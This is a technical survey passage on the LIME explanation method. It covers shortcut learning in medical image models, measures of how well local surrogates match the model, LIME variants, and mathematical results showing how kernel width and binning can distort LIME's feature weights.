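LIME did poorly in one test on tabular data. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced human users with an algorithm that learned to detect a fault from explanations. The fault was a pair of correlated features carrying the same information. With LIME explanations, the algorithm was right 55% to 57% of the time, about as often as when it saw only the model's predictions, and making the fault stronger did not help. With SHAP, a related method based on Shapley values, its accuracy rose from 75% for the weakest version of the fault to 99.7% for the strongest.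 The result covers one type of fault in one dataset, but that type is very common in medical records.

Whether an explanation reveals a fault can depend on which case the user chooses to explain. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to tell sheep from cows with the help of a planted red patch. It then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A heat map of that photograph could not highlight the missing patch. The researchers found the patch by tracing the error to the most influential training image. LIME has the same limitation for images and text, since its interpretable representation contains only the parts present in the input.

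### How researchers found the hospital artefacts

The most cited medical example of a hidden shortcut began with tests on X-rays from different hospitals, not with an explanation. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network. The 95% confidence interval for the Indiana result was wide (0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

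Of the two training hospitals, Mount Sinai had pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and NIH in 1.2%, so a network could score well by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the two training hospitals.

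The researchers then varied the imbalance between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate of pneumonia constant. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on internal images and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a heat map, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the error changed with it.

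Heat maps helped show how the network identified hospitals by highlighting a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But the token was only one of many clues. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. LIME would probably do badly here because it hides some patches and measures how the prediction changes. If the remaining patches still identify the hospital, no single patch gets much weight.

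A network could perfectly distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays. The researchers later learned that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. Only by going through the images by hand did they notice that the emergency images were stored with inverted colours and carried distinctive text. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite this study as a reason to use interpretability tools, but it is at least as good a reason to test models at other hospitals.

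External testing also exposed shortcut learning in COVID-19 detectors. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that their models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Several shortcuts documented by other researchers would be easier for LIME to reveal because they occupy a definite place in the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical marks on skin, chest drains and left/right markers. It also lists the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, whose effect on the image need not be confined to one place.

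### From a suspicious explanation to a repair

A suspicious explanation can suggest that a model has a fault, but it doesn't confirm one. To do that, researchers have to change the suspected feature and see whether the model fails. If they then repair the model, they have to test it under the conditions that caused the failure to show that the repair worked. Many papers that use LIME don't report both tests.

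In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained three networks to detect lung cancer in CT scans, with accuracies of 98.61%, 97.91% and 93.75%. The networks' predictions correlated at about 0.99, but their LIME explanations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. In every misclassified scan, the patches LIME highlighted lay mostly outside the lungs. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reach the same answers by different visual reasoning, and that errors are associated with attention to the wrong region.

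Both conclusions may be right, but the study doesn't establish either. The accuracies fit a test set of 144 images, which would mean only two, three and nine errors. Poudel and Veksler don't report comparing repeated LIME runs on the same network, so part of the disagreement could be noise in LIME. They also didn't alter the regions outside the lungs to see whether the predictions changed, test the networks at another hospital or attempt a repair, though their finding is a good reason to do these things.

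Other recent papers use LIME mainly to illustrate a model's predictions. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) applies LIME and SHAP to a power-system fault detector that is 99% accurate, and uses a language model to put the results into words. The paper emphasises the detector's accuracy and the explanations' fidelity and stability scores, not flaws in the detector. Padmanabhan and colleagues illustrate LIME with a heart-disease model that they did not test on separate patients, which is reasonable in a tutorial. Plausible explanations of this kind are weak evidence that a model is sound, since a model that relies on a hidden shortcut can produce them too.

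In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied an industrial inspection model that flags a product as defective if its photograph differs too much from photographs of good products. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, rather than LIME, to trace the model's output back to its inputs. Most of the relevance fell on the actual defects, but some fell on irrelevant background. When they broke the explanation down by level of detail as well as by position, they found that the background contribution came mostly from very fine detail in the image.

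If the model depended on fine detail, smoother images should make it miss more defects, even though their quality is better. To test this, the researchers switched to a smoother method of shrinking the photographs, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. They then added a layer that blurs each image before the model processes it. The repaired model had an F1 score of 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one.

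The change in conditions was simulated rather than observed in a factory, but the explanation led to a prediction that could have turned out false. LIME's usual patches might have shown that the background mattered, but they would not have isolated the effect of fine detail, which is spread over the whole image like a sepia tone.

The same study includes a medical case in which the flaw was not fully fixed. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector on top of an existing medical image model, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative X-rays from one of its two data sources. Explanations showed that the underlying model treated COVID-19 images as similar because of text printed on them. Splitting the results by source also exposed the high error rate, but the explanations pointed to a cause and did not require knowing where each image came from.

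Once researchers know the shortcut, they can try to remove it in several ways. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained so that its output does not depend on whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back. This network did better than a standard one on data from an outside hospital. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repair methods on image datasets with few examples and very strong planted shortcuts. Methods that use explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent method adds copies of training images, changed just enough to flip the model's decision, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.

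Most of the methods they compared need to know which training images contain the shortcut, and labelling them by hand is often impractical. One way to automate this is to compute heat maps for many images and group similar maps, so that a person can review a few groups instead of thousands of cases. This can work for a signal that is hard to see in a single image. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reports that grouping clearly separated chest X-rays with a planted change in brightness, while a comparison of the concepts inside the network missed it. But Delzer and Bender found that grouping struggled when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. Images without the shortcut are also needed to check a repair, and the validation data contained so few that the researchers could not reliably tell which repaired model was best.

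## How closely does the local surrogate match the model?

LIME's weights come from the surrogate and describe the black-box model only where the two give similar outputs. Anyone who can query the model can check this by running both on the same inputs, but the measured agreement depends heavily on which inputs they choose.

### Scoring the match

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures fidelity by the average squared disagreement:

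$$D_\mu(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\bigl[(g(X) - f(X))^2\bigr].$$

As before, $f$ is the black-box model and $g$ is the surrogate. The evaluation distribution $\mu$ determines how inputs are drawn for comparing them, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. If the model gives a patient 0.8 and the surrogate gives 0.65, that input contributes a squared difference of $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ to the average. The average is zero when the two agree perfectly on the inputs drawn.

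The Brier score, a common penalty for probability forecasts, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the model and the surrogate both output probabilities, and the model's were exactly right, $D_\mu$ would be the average increase in Brier score from using the surrogate's probabilities instead of the model's.

The common substitute is the local $R^2$:

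$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average output over the same inputs. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means that it does worse. Burger's Target-Model Skill has the same form but lets the evaluator choose what to compare the surrogate with.

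$R^2$ measures the surrogate's error relative to the variance of the model's outputs, so values from different cases are hard to compare. Suppose a surrogate's average squared error is 0.01. If the model's outputs have a variance of 0.04, $R^2$ is 0.75. In a flatter region with a variance of 0.0125, the same error gives an $R^2$ of 0.2. A surrogate with a high $R^2$ can also make errors large enough to matter. If half of the model's outputs are 0.1 and half are 0.9, a surrogate with an $R^2$ of 0.9 still has a typical error of about 0.13.

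Nanduri and colleagues compute $R^2$ on the perturbations around each test case and report the average over all cases. That average can be high even if the surrogate fits a few cases badly, and readers most need a warning about those cases.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that even surrogates with a high $R^2$ can miss what makes a neural network predict better than a simpler model. Several of these surrogates predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small part of the network's behaviour that a surrogate fails to reproduce may be the reason someone chose a network. A surrogate also copies the model's mistakes, including any asthma rule. Burger notes that earlier studies have also documented deliberate manipulation, in which a developer builds a model so that its explanations look harmless.

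### One surrogate, several scores

Suppose an evaluator divides the inputs into regions $A_1, \ldots, A_K$. The overall disagreement is then a weighted average of the disagreement in each region:

$$D_\mu(g, f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\, D_{\mu(\cdot \mid A_k)}(g, f).$$

The weight $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of evaluation inputs that fall in region $k$, so a region with few inputs hardly affects the total, even if it surrounds the case the surrogate is supposed to explain.

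Burger measured this effect with a small neural network trained on an artificial dataset in which two classes form interlocking crescents. The explanations covered 50 points where the network's output was between 0.49 and 0.51. For each point, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate (a weighted sum converted to a value between 0 and 1) to 3,000 perturbations and scored it on 4,500 new ones.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of evaluation inputs | Squared disagreement | Skill compared with a constant guess |
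|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

The surrogate and the network disagreed about twice as much near the explained points as they did overall. The region nearest those points contributes less than a tenth of the overall score because so few inputs fall there. At the explained points themselves, the surrogate's output differed from the network's by 0.19 on average, so where the network gave 0.5, a typical surrogate might give 0.31 or 0.69.

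More features would make the nearest region emptier still. With ten features instead of two, the same bell-shaped cloud would put fewer than two inputs in a billion within 0.3 of the centre. (A sensible radius would also grow with the number of features, but the problem remains.)

These figures are not estimates of LIME's own error. Burger deliberately chose points on the network's decision boundary, where its output switches class and is hard to imitate. The surrogates also weighted every perturbation equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to those closer to the input being explained.

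However, LIME itself showed the same pattern on similar data. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on crescent-shaped classes and explained three of its predictions with LIME's default settings. They drew circles of different sizes around each explained point and checked how well the surrogate's classifications matched the forest's inside each circle. The match was significantly worse in small circles than in large ones.

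The plots suggest why. The three points lay in different parts of the data, and the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each, but the three surrogates had boundaries with similar slopes. The surrogates had captured the overall shape of the forest's boundary. Features that matter everywhere had hidden the effects of features that matter only near the explained point, and a local explanation is meant to show those local effects.

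Narrowing the kernel raised the average local score on the crescents from 0.89 to 0.96. It helped much less on real data, where the score rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on a credit dataset and fell from 0.85 to 0.83 on a tennis dataset. *s-LIME* (2022) calls this a "locality-fidelity paradox", because one would expect a smaller region to be easier to imitate. A narrow kernel leaves LIME with few perturbations that carry any weight, which partly explains the paradox. The s-LIME method therefore draws the perturbations differently and weights them all equally.

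No single region suits every purpose. In the alarm example, the surrogate that was exact for changes in one finding did worse than a constant guess over all eight combinations. Burger recommends choosing the inputs to suit the intended use, then scoring the surrogate on new observations both across the neighbourhood and close to the explained case. The quickest check is to compare the surrogate's output with the model's for the explained case, which takes one query.

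### Inputs the model will never meet

The inputs used to fit the surrogate matter as much as those used to score it. A model is trained on real records, and that training doesn't determine what it should output for impossible ones. LIME fits the surrogate to the model's outputs for impossible records anyway, as with the impossible blood pressures. The surrogate's weights then partly describe how the model treats inputs it will never be given, and a feature can look important only because the model behaves oddly on those inputs.

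Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, describe the same problem in methods that shuffle one column of a dataset to measure how much the predictions worsen. Shuffling can create records of retired children, or of people who graduated from high school before they were born. They instead estimate each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the others can't account for. They first convert the values to a bell-curve scale, which keeps the results within the observed range. In an example with two strongly correlated features, the new points stayed among the real ones.

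Burger measures unusual inputs and impossible ones separately. The radius and perimeter of a breast tumour have a correlation of about 0.998. When Burger perturbed them independently, a test calibrated to flag 10% of real pairs as unusual flagged 66% of the new pairs. Perturbing them in a way that preserved the correlation reduced this to 12%. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, both methods gave about 7%.

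Preserving correlations between features did not prevent impossible values. Burger perturbed age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours in US census records. Adding bell-curve noise to each feature independently produced impossible values in 72.9% of the new records, and noise that preserved the correlations did so in 73.2%. Most of these values were negative capital gains or losses. If a person has zero of both, symmetrical noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of the perturbations. Resampling real records from similar people produced no impossible values.

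LIME's own sampler broke physical constraints in only 0.2% of the records it generated. But that test used a different set of features, consisting of age, working hours and four categories, such as occupation and marital status. It left out capital gains and losses, so the contrast with 73% reflects the choice of features more than the quality of LIME's sampler. Almost all of LIME's records contained fractional ages or hours, which are harmless, and 4.5% fell outside the dataset's limits on age and working hours.

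An unrealistic perturbation can be useful when an engineer wants to know how a model reacts to a failed sensor that sends an absurd value. Burger objects to the undisclosed use of such inputs in an explanation that is supposed to cover plausible records.

With images, the problem comes from the fill that replaces a removed patch, as Sokol and Flach showed with snow. In an example from *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026), a network recognises a band-aid, but none of the eight fills tested, including black and several kinds of average colour, led LIME to rank the band-aid's patch first. A fill can fail because it resembles what it replaces or because the outline of the filled patch still reveals the object.

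LILI uses a generative model to paint a plausible background over the removed patches, and it did rank the band-aid first. Removing only the exact patch sometimes left a few pixels of rose hips at the edge, which the generative model used to paint the rose hips back in. Widening the removed area by eight pixels solved this.

A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 30.5 with LIME's average colours to 6.7 with LILI, but the explanations improved less. To score them, Lindl and colleagues cropped each image to the highlighted region and combined the size of the crop with whether the network still recognised the image. LILI's best average score was −1.82 and LIME's was −1.63, where lower is better. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4 for LIME, and its rankings varied slightly more between runs. Its generative model was also trained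 on photographs of places and faces, so a hospital could not assume that it would fill in an X-ray plausibly.

Text has a similar problem, because deleting words turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to replace the removed words so that each perturbation is a fluent sentence. The other words stay unchanged, which isolates the effect of each replacement. On film reviews, its AUC for identifying the words that human annotators had marked as important was 34% higher than LIME's.

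That result shows agreement with people, not fidelity to the classifier. If the classifier relied on an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation would highlight that word and score lower for it. Mihaila and colleagues also tested only texts that the classifier got right. And the language model chooses replacements to preserve or reverse the predicted label, so the result may depend on which words the language model associates with each label.

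### How much a realistic sample changes the explanation

In the last experiment, Burger changed only the source of the perturbations and kept the model and LIME's fitting procedure the same. The model was a random forest trained on the six census features, and Burger explained its predictions for 250 people. For the reference explanation, Burger resampled complete records from the 150 training records most similar to each person. The alternatives were a second draw from the same 150, a version with the columns shuffled separately, and LIME's own sampler. Burger scored every surrogate on the 50 real records most similar to the person in a separate part of the data.

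| Source of perturbations | Top feature differs from reference | Squared disagreement on similar real records | Error at the explained case | Perturbations flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete similar records (reference) | – | 0.0064 | 0.043 | 4.2% |
| Second draw of the same kind | 8.0% | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 4.2% |
| Similar records, all columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 4.8% |
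| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 35.9% |

The 8% is ordinary variation between runs. Shuffling the columns changed the top feature in a fifth of cases but left the disagreement between surrogate and model almost unchanged, and reduced the error at the explained case. Two surrogates can therefore match the model about equally well and still rank different features first. A reviewer who sees only the fidelity score cannot choose between them.

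LIME's own sampler did worse on both measures of fit, and its top feature differed from the reference surrogate's more than 83% of the time, the rate expected from choosing among six features at random. The two surrogates seem to describe the model's behaviour over different ranges of data. The 150 most similar people probably have much the same occupation and marital status, so those features vary little in the data used to fit the reference surrogate. They vary a lot in LIME's samples, which are drawn from the whole population.

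Burger warns against reading the 90% as an error rate. LIME's sampler differs from the reference in several ways, including how widely it spreads the perturbations, which population it draws from and whether it preserves relationships between features, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the change. The reference explanation isn't known to be correct either. Scoring on similar real records suits an explanation about plausible people, but it may not suit one about hypothetical changes. All ten random splits came from one dataset.

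The experiment also switched off the division into quartiles and used only 1,500 perturbations, so the 90% may not hold for the default settings.

### Surrogates that fit better

A surrogate can fit badly because its perturbations are in the wrong place or because it is too simple for the model. Knab and colleagues separate these two causes in their survey and list dozens of LIME variants that address one or both. They found that about half of the variants had no public code and that many studies compared a new variant only with standard LIME. Studies of the three methods below report large gains, but they define and measure those gains differently.

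Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, address both causes with a method called HF-LIME. It draws perturbations directly from a ball around the explained case, so it doesn't need to reduce the weight of distant ones afterwards. It then replaces the weighted sum with a surrogate made of hinges:

$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_{q} \beta_q\, h_q(z), \qquad \text{with terms such as } h(z) = \max(0,\, z_j - t).$$

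This hinge is zero until feature $j$ reaches the value $t$ and rises linearly after that. Several hinges together can approximate a curve, and products of hinges can represent interactions between features. For the alarm model, one hinge could represent a risk that stays flat until lactate reaches 2.4 and then climbs.

Across five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared disagreement) averaged 64.8% lower than LIME's. But Shrestha and colleagues drew the test inputs the same way as HF-LIME's training inputs, which puts LIME at a disadvantage. On a breast cancer dataset, LIME's error reached 0.985 with the default kernel width. A surrogate that always output 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5, so the test inputs were evidently far from the region where LIME's surrogate had been fitted.

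A fairer comparison for HF-LIME is LEMON, an earlier method that draws perturbations from the same kind of ball but keeps a linear surrogate. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. Better perturbations account for much of the gain, without making the explanation harder to read. On the breast cancer network at the default width, however, HF-LIME's curved surrogate had a higher error than LEMON's linear one (0.287 versus 0.228).

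Shrestha and colleagues state that hinges are about as readable as a linear model, but they did not test this with readers. A reader would have to follow the position and slope of each hinge, plus any products. HF-LIME can combine all the hinges for a feature into one number, but that number doesn't show where the effect starts or changes direction. The error scores apply to the full curved surrogate, so someone who reads only the combined numbers loses some of the fidelity that the curves added.

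Decision trees offer another way to represent thresholds and combinations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit an ordinary tree to the perturbations, convert it to a small neural network and train it further. An ordinary tree asks a series of yes/no questions, such as whether lactate is above 2.4. The neural version replaces each sharp threshold with a gradual transition, $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and a larger $\gamma$ makes the transition sharper. They compared the surrogates on eight datasets by their local $R^2$ for a network with four hidden layers. Five of the eight show the range:

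| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree beat the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, all except Ames Housing, which has 80 features. GLIME, a LIME variant that keeps a linear surrogate but improves the sampling, reached 0.913 on Ames Housing and also beat the neural tree on Breast Cancer. A more flexible surrogate is therefore not always the best remedy, and an assessor should compare several before accepting a less readable one.

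In the neural tree, transitions are gradual and a case partly follows both branches at every split, so no single path determines the output, although Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a reader can still trace a path through the tree. On California Housing, the ordinary tree already achieved most of the gain with sharp thresholds that a person can follow. The neural tree also takes more computation, and on Digits its explanations varied noticeably more between runs.

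*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) keeps the surrogate linear but fits it to points near the model's decision boundary. If a patient is far from that boundary, nearly all the perturbations around the patient get the same classification, so a surrogate fitted to them shows little about what would change it. ABLE starts with 150 slightly altered copies of the patient's data. It pushes each copy just far enough to change the model's classification, then pushes the result back until the classification changes again. This gives a pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary for each copy, and ABLE fits a logistic surrogate to the 300 points.

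Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE on six datasets, with three networks for each. The best version had an average $R^2$ of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. For one network trained on forest-cover data, the scores were 0.972 for ABLE and 0.026 for LIME. An ABLE version came first in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network.

However, the study scored each method on its own kind of neighbourhood. ABLE's test inputs lay within a small radius of the explained case, while LIME's came from its own, broader sampling. Burger's experiment shows that changing the region alone can double the disagreement. The gap between 0.906 and 0.502 therefore reflects both a better surrogate and a different test, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

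ABLE's explanation is as easy to read as any other weighted sum, but its weights describe the model at the nearest point where the decision would change. If a patient is far from the boundary, that point may represent a very different patient. The explanation therefore suits a doctor who wants to know what would reverse a recommendation better than an investigator who wants to know how the model treats patients like the original one.

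The method also doesn't ensure that the points are realistic. Khadka and colleagues convert categories to numbers and then add continuous noise, so the surrogate can learn from a mushroom whose odour lies between two categories. Three of the four versions need the model's gradients, which an outside assessor may not have. The version that needs only the model's outputs had an average $R^2$ of 0.831.

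## What does the mathematics guarantee, and what does it rule out?

A proof can cover every model of a given kind, whereas a fidelity measurement covers only one surrogate on the inputs tested. Most proofs about LIME concern models that people can already interpret, such as linear models and small decision trees, because the right explanation is then known in advance. Explaining these models correctly doesn't establish that LIME explains neural networks well, but failing to do so would be a reason to doubt it.

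### LIME on a straight line

Garreau and von Luxburg first analysed a simplified version of LIME applied to a linear model, $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$. They drew the perturbations from a bell curve with the same spread in every column and used the quartiles of that curve as bins. Each perturbation $x$ of the explained case $\xi$ gets the weight $\exp(-\lVert x - \xi\rVert^2 / 2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width. This distance is between raw measurements, whereas the LIME package computes it between lists of ones and zeros. They also left out the ridge penalty and feature selection.

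As the number of perturbations grows, the coefficient of feature $j$ then settles at a fixed value, which one can write as

$$\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr).$$

Here $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the kernel-weighted average of feature $j$ over the perturbations that land in the case's own bin, and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the same average over the rest. The surrogate's input for each feature is 1 if the perturbation lands in that bin and 0 otherwise. Least squares gives such an input a weight equal to the difference in average output between the two groups. The other features average out because LIME draws each feature independently. For a linear model, the difference in average output is then the slope times the difference in the feature's average, which gives the formula.

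So a feature with a slope of zero gets a coefficient of zero, and doubling a slope doubles its coefficient. But the factor in brackets varies between features, so the coefficients may not rank them correctly. Garreau and von Luxburg tested the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight other features that the model doesn't use. LIME gave the unused features coefficients near zero, but it gave $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose slopes are equal in size, coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. They advise against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients.

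### How an important feature vanishes

The factor in brackets can also be zero. Suppose a feature follows the standard bell curve, with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the case has the value 0.5. Its quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.674. The perturbations centre on 0, while the kernel favours values near 0.5. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a third, centred on

$$\tilde\mu = \frac{0.5}{1 + \nu^2}.$$

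At a kernel width of about 0.69, this centre is 0.337, the exact middle of the bin. The weighted perturbations are then symmetrical around the bin and average 0.337 both inside and outside it, so the coefficient is zero whether the true slope is 10 or 10,000.

The table applies the formula to a slope of 10 at several widths.

| Kernel width | Average inside the bin | Average outside the bin | Coefficient |
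|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.32 | −0.11 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −1.1 |

Below the critical width, the coefficient's sign reverses, and a reader would probably conclude that raising the feature lowers the output. The coefficient is still correct in a narrow sense, because the weighted perturbations outside the bin have higher values than those inside it, but most readers want to know how the output changes as the feature increases.

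In an experiment by Garreau and von Luxburg, setting LIME's kernel width to 0.53 removed $x_2$ from the explanation of $10x_1 - 10x_2$, while $x_1$ kept a substantial coefficient. Very small widths shrink every coefficient to zero, so that effect did not cause the removal of $x_2$.

They also derived the surrogate's error at the explained case, which is generally not zero even when the model is linear. The surrogate's output there equals the model's output at the average perturbation inside the case's bins. If the model in the example is $10x$, it outputs 5 for the case, while the surrogate outputs about 3.4 at the critical width. Using more perturbations doesn't close this gap, which disappears only if the average happens to match the case or the errors from several features cancel out.

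### The default settings for tables

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) came much closer to analyzing LIME as the package implements it. They used the package's weights, allowed bins taken from real data, and covered any model with bounded outputs. They still assumed continuous columns, no feature selection and no ridge penalty.

With a wide kernel, a feature's coefficient is the model's average output when the feature falls in the same bin as the case being explained, minus the average when it falls in any other bin. For any bounded model, a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero at any kernel width, apart from sampling noise. The proof relies on LIME sampling that feature independently of the others, so that its bin gives no information about the model's output.

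This partly answers Rudin's objection that an explanation may include a correlated feature that the model doesn't use. In the limit of many perturbations, default LIME for tables gives no weight to such a feature, because it samples features independently. That same independent sampling produces impossible patients. A sampler that preserves correlations gives more realistic records but can assign weight to an unused feature that is correlated with a used one. Even with independent sampling, a coefficient of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature.

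For a linear model, the default coefficient is

$$\beta_j = a_j \times \bigl(\text{mean of the case's bin} - \text{average of the other bins' means}\bigr).$$

The coefficients no longer depend on the kernel width, so changing the width cannot reduce one to zero. The feature in the worked example would get a coefficient of about 0.44 times its slope at any width. The choice of bins can still reduce a coefficient to zero. If the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the case has the value 1, four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, which gives a factor of 3.3. Five bins have means of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the case lies in the middle one, so the factor is zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg went from four bins to five in an experiment with ten such features, all ten coefficients fell to nearly zero.

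The default of four bins is not always safe either. If a skewed blood test has bin means of 1, 2, 4 and 9, it drops out of the explanation for a patient in the third bin, because the other three means also average 4.

Two patients who share a bin in every column get the same explanation and the same surrogate output, apart from noise, even if the model scores them very differently. When the scores differ, the surrogate cannot match the model for both patients. For non-linear models, the explanation also depends on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a smooth non-linear model on wine data, and one feature's coefficient changed sign as they varied the width.

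### False signals from trees

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives one output for each box. Random forests do the same with smaller boxes. LIME's coefficients for a sum of models are the sums of its coefficients for each model, so one can study a single box and add up the results.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if lactate and heart rate are both in their top quarter, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with lactate in the top quarter and heart rate in the bottom quarter, the output is 0, and changing lactate alone would not alter it. But with a wide kernel, the average output is 0.25 when lactate is in the top quarter and 0 when it is not, so LIME gives lactate a coefficient of 0.25 and heart rate a coefficient of about −0.08.

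The package measures distance by counting the columns in which a perturbation leaves the patient's bins, regardless of how far it moves. A box very far from the patient in heart rate can therefore still influence the lactate coefficient if it lines up with the patient in lactate. Garreau and von Luxburg found this artefact in a tree trained on a function with a single bump. Cases far from the bump still got large coefficients if they were aligned with it, even though the tree's predictions were completely flat there.

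They expect such alignments to matter less when the data has many columns. They also suggest using a distance that takes the raw measurements into account, which might reduce the artefact. However, their earlier analysis used such a distance, and the kernel width could then make a feature vanish from the explanation. Replacing the default distance may therefore reduce the artefact but introduce this other problem.

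### Text and images

LIME does not need to bin text, so those cancellations cannot occur. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found that if a model checks only whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0. They also tried a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave all three words large weights, with the largest for "food", and gave the other words weights near zero.

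Many linear text models represent each word by its TF-IDF value, which is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in other documents. For these models, LIME's weight is approximately 1.36 times the model's coefficient times that value. The derivation assumes an unlimited kernel width, but it matched experiments at the default width well. For a more complicated model the width could still reverse an explanation: the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. (The default is 0.25 on the same scale.)

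*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) begins with a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a given shape is bright. When LIME fills removed patches with black, a patch that contains the whole shape gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spans $p$ patches, each of them gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ with a wide kernel. So if the shape extends by a single pixel into a second patch, the first patch's coefficient falls from 1 to about $1/2$. The two findings in the alarm model shared their weight of 0.6 for the same reason.

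For a linear image model, the coefficient of patch $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in \text{patch } j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u),$$

where $\lambda_u$ is the model's coefficient for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value and $\bar\xi_u$ is the value LIME fills in. A uniformly white patch filled with its own average colour gets exactly zero, however strongly the model responds to white. This is the extreme form of the problem that Sokol and Flach observed with snow.

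The formula also connects LIME with integrated gradients, another attribution method. This method starts from a baseline image, here the one with every patch filled in, and moves in a straight line to the real photograph. It averages each pixel's gradient (the output's response to a tiny change) along the way and multiplies that by the pixel's total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_u = (\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\bigl(\bar\xi + t(\xi - \bar\xi)\bigr)\,dt.$$

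In a linear model the gradient is $\lambda_u$ everywhere, so summing $\mathrm{IG}_u$ over a patch gives LIME's coefficient exactly. For other smooth models the two match only approximately. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five highest-ranked patches from each method by dividing the number of patches in both lists by the number in at least one of the two lists.

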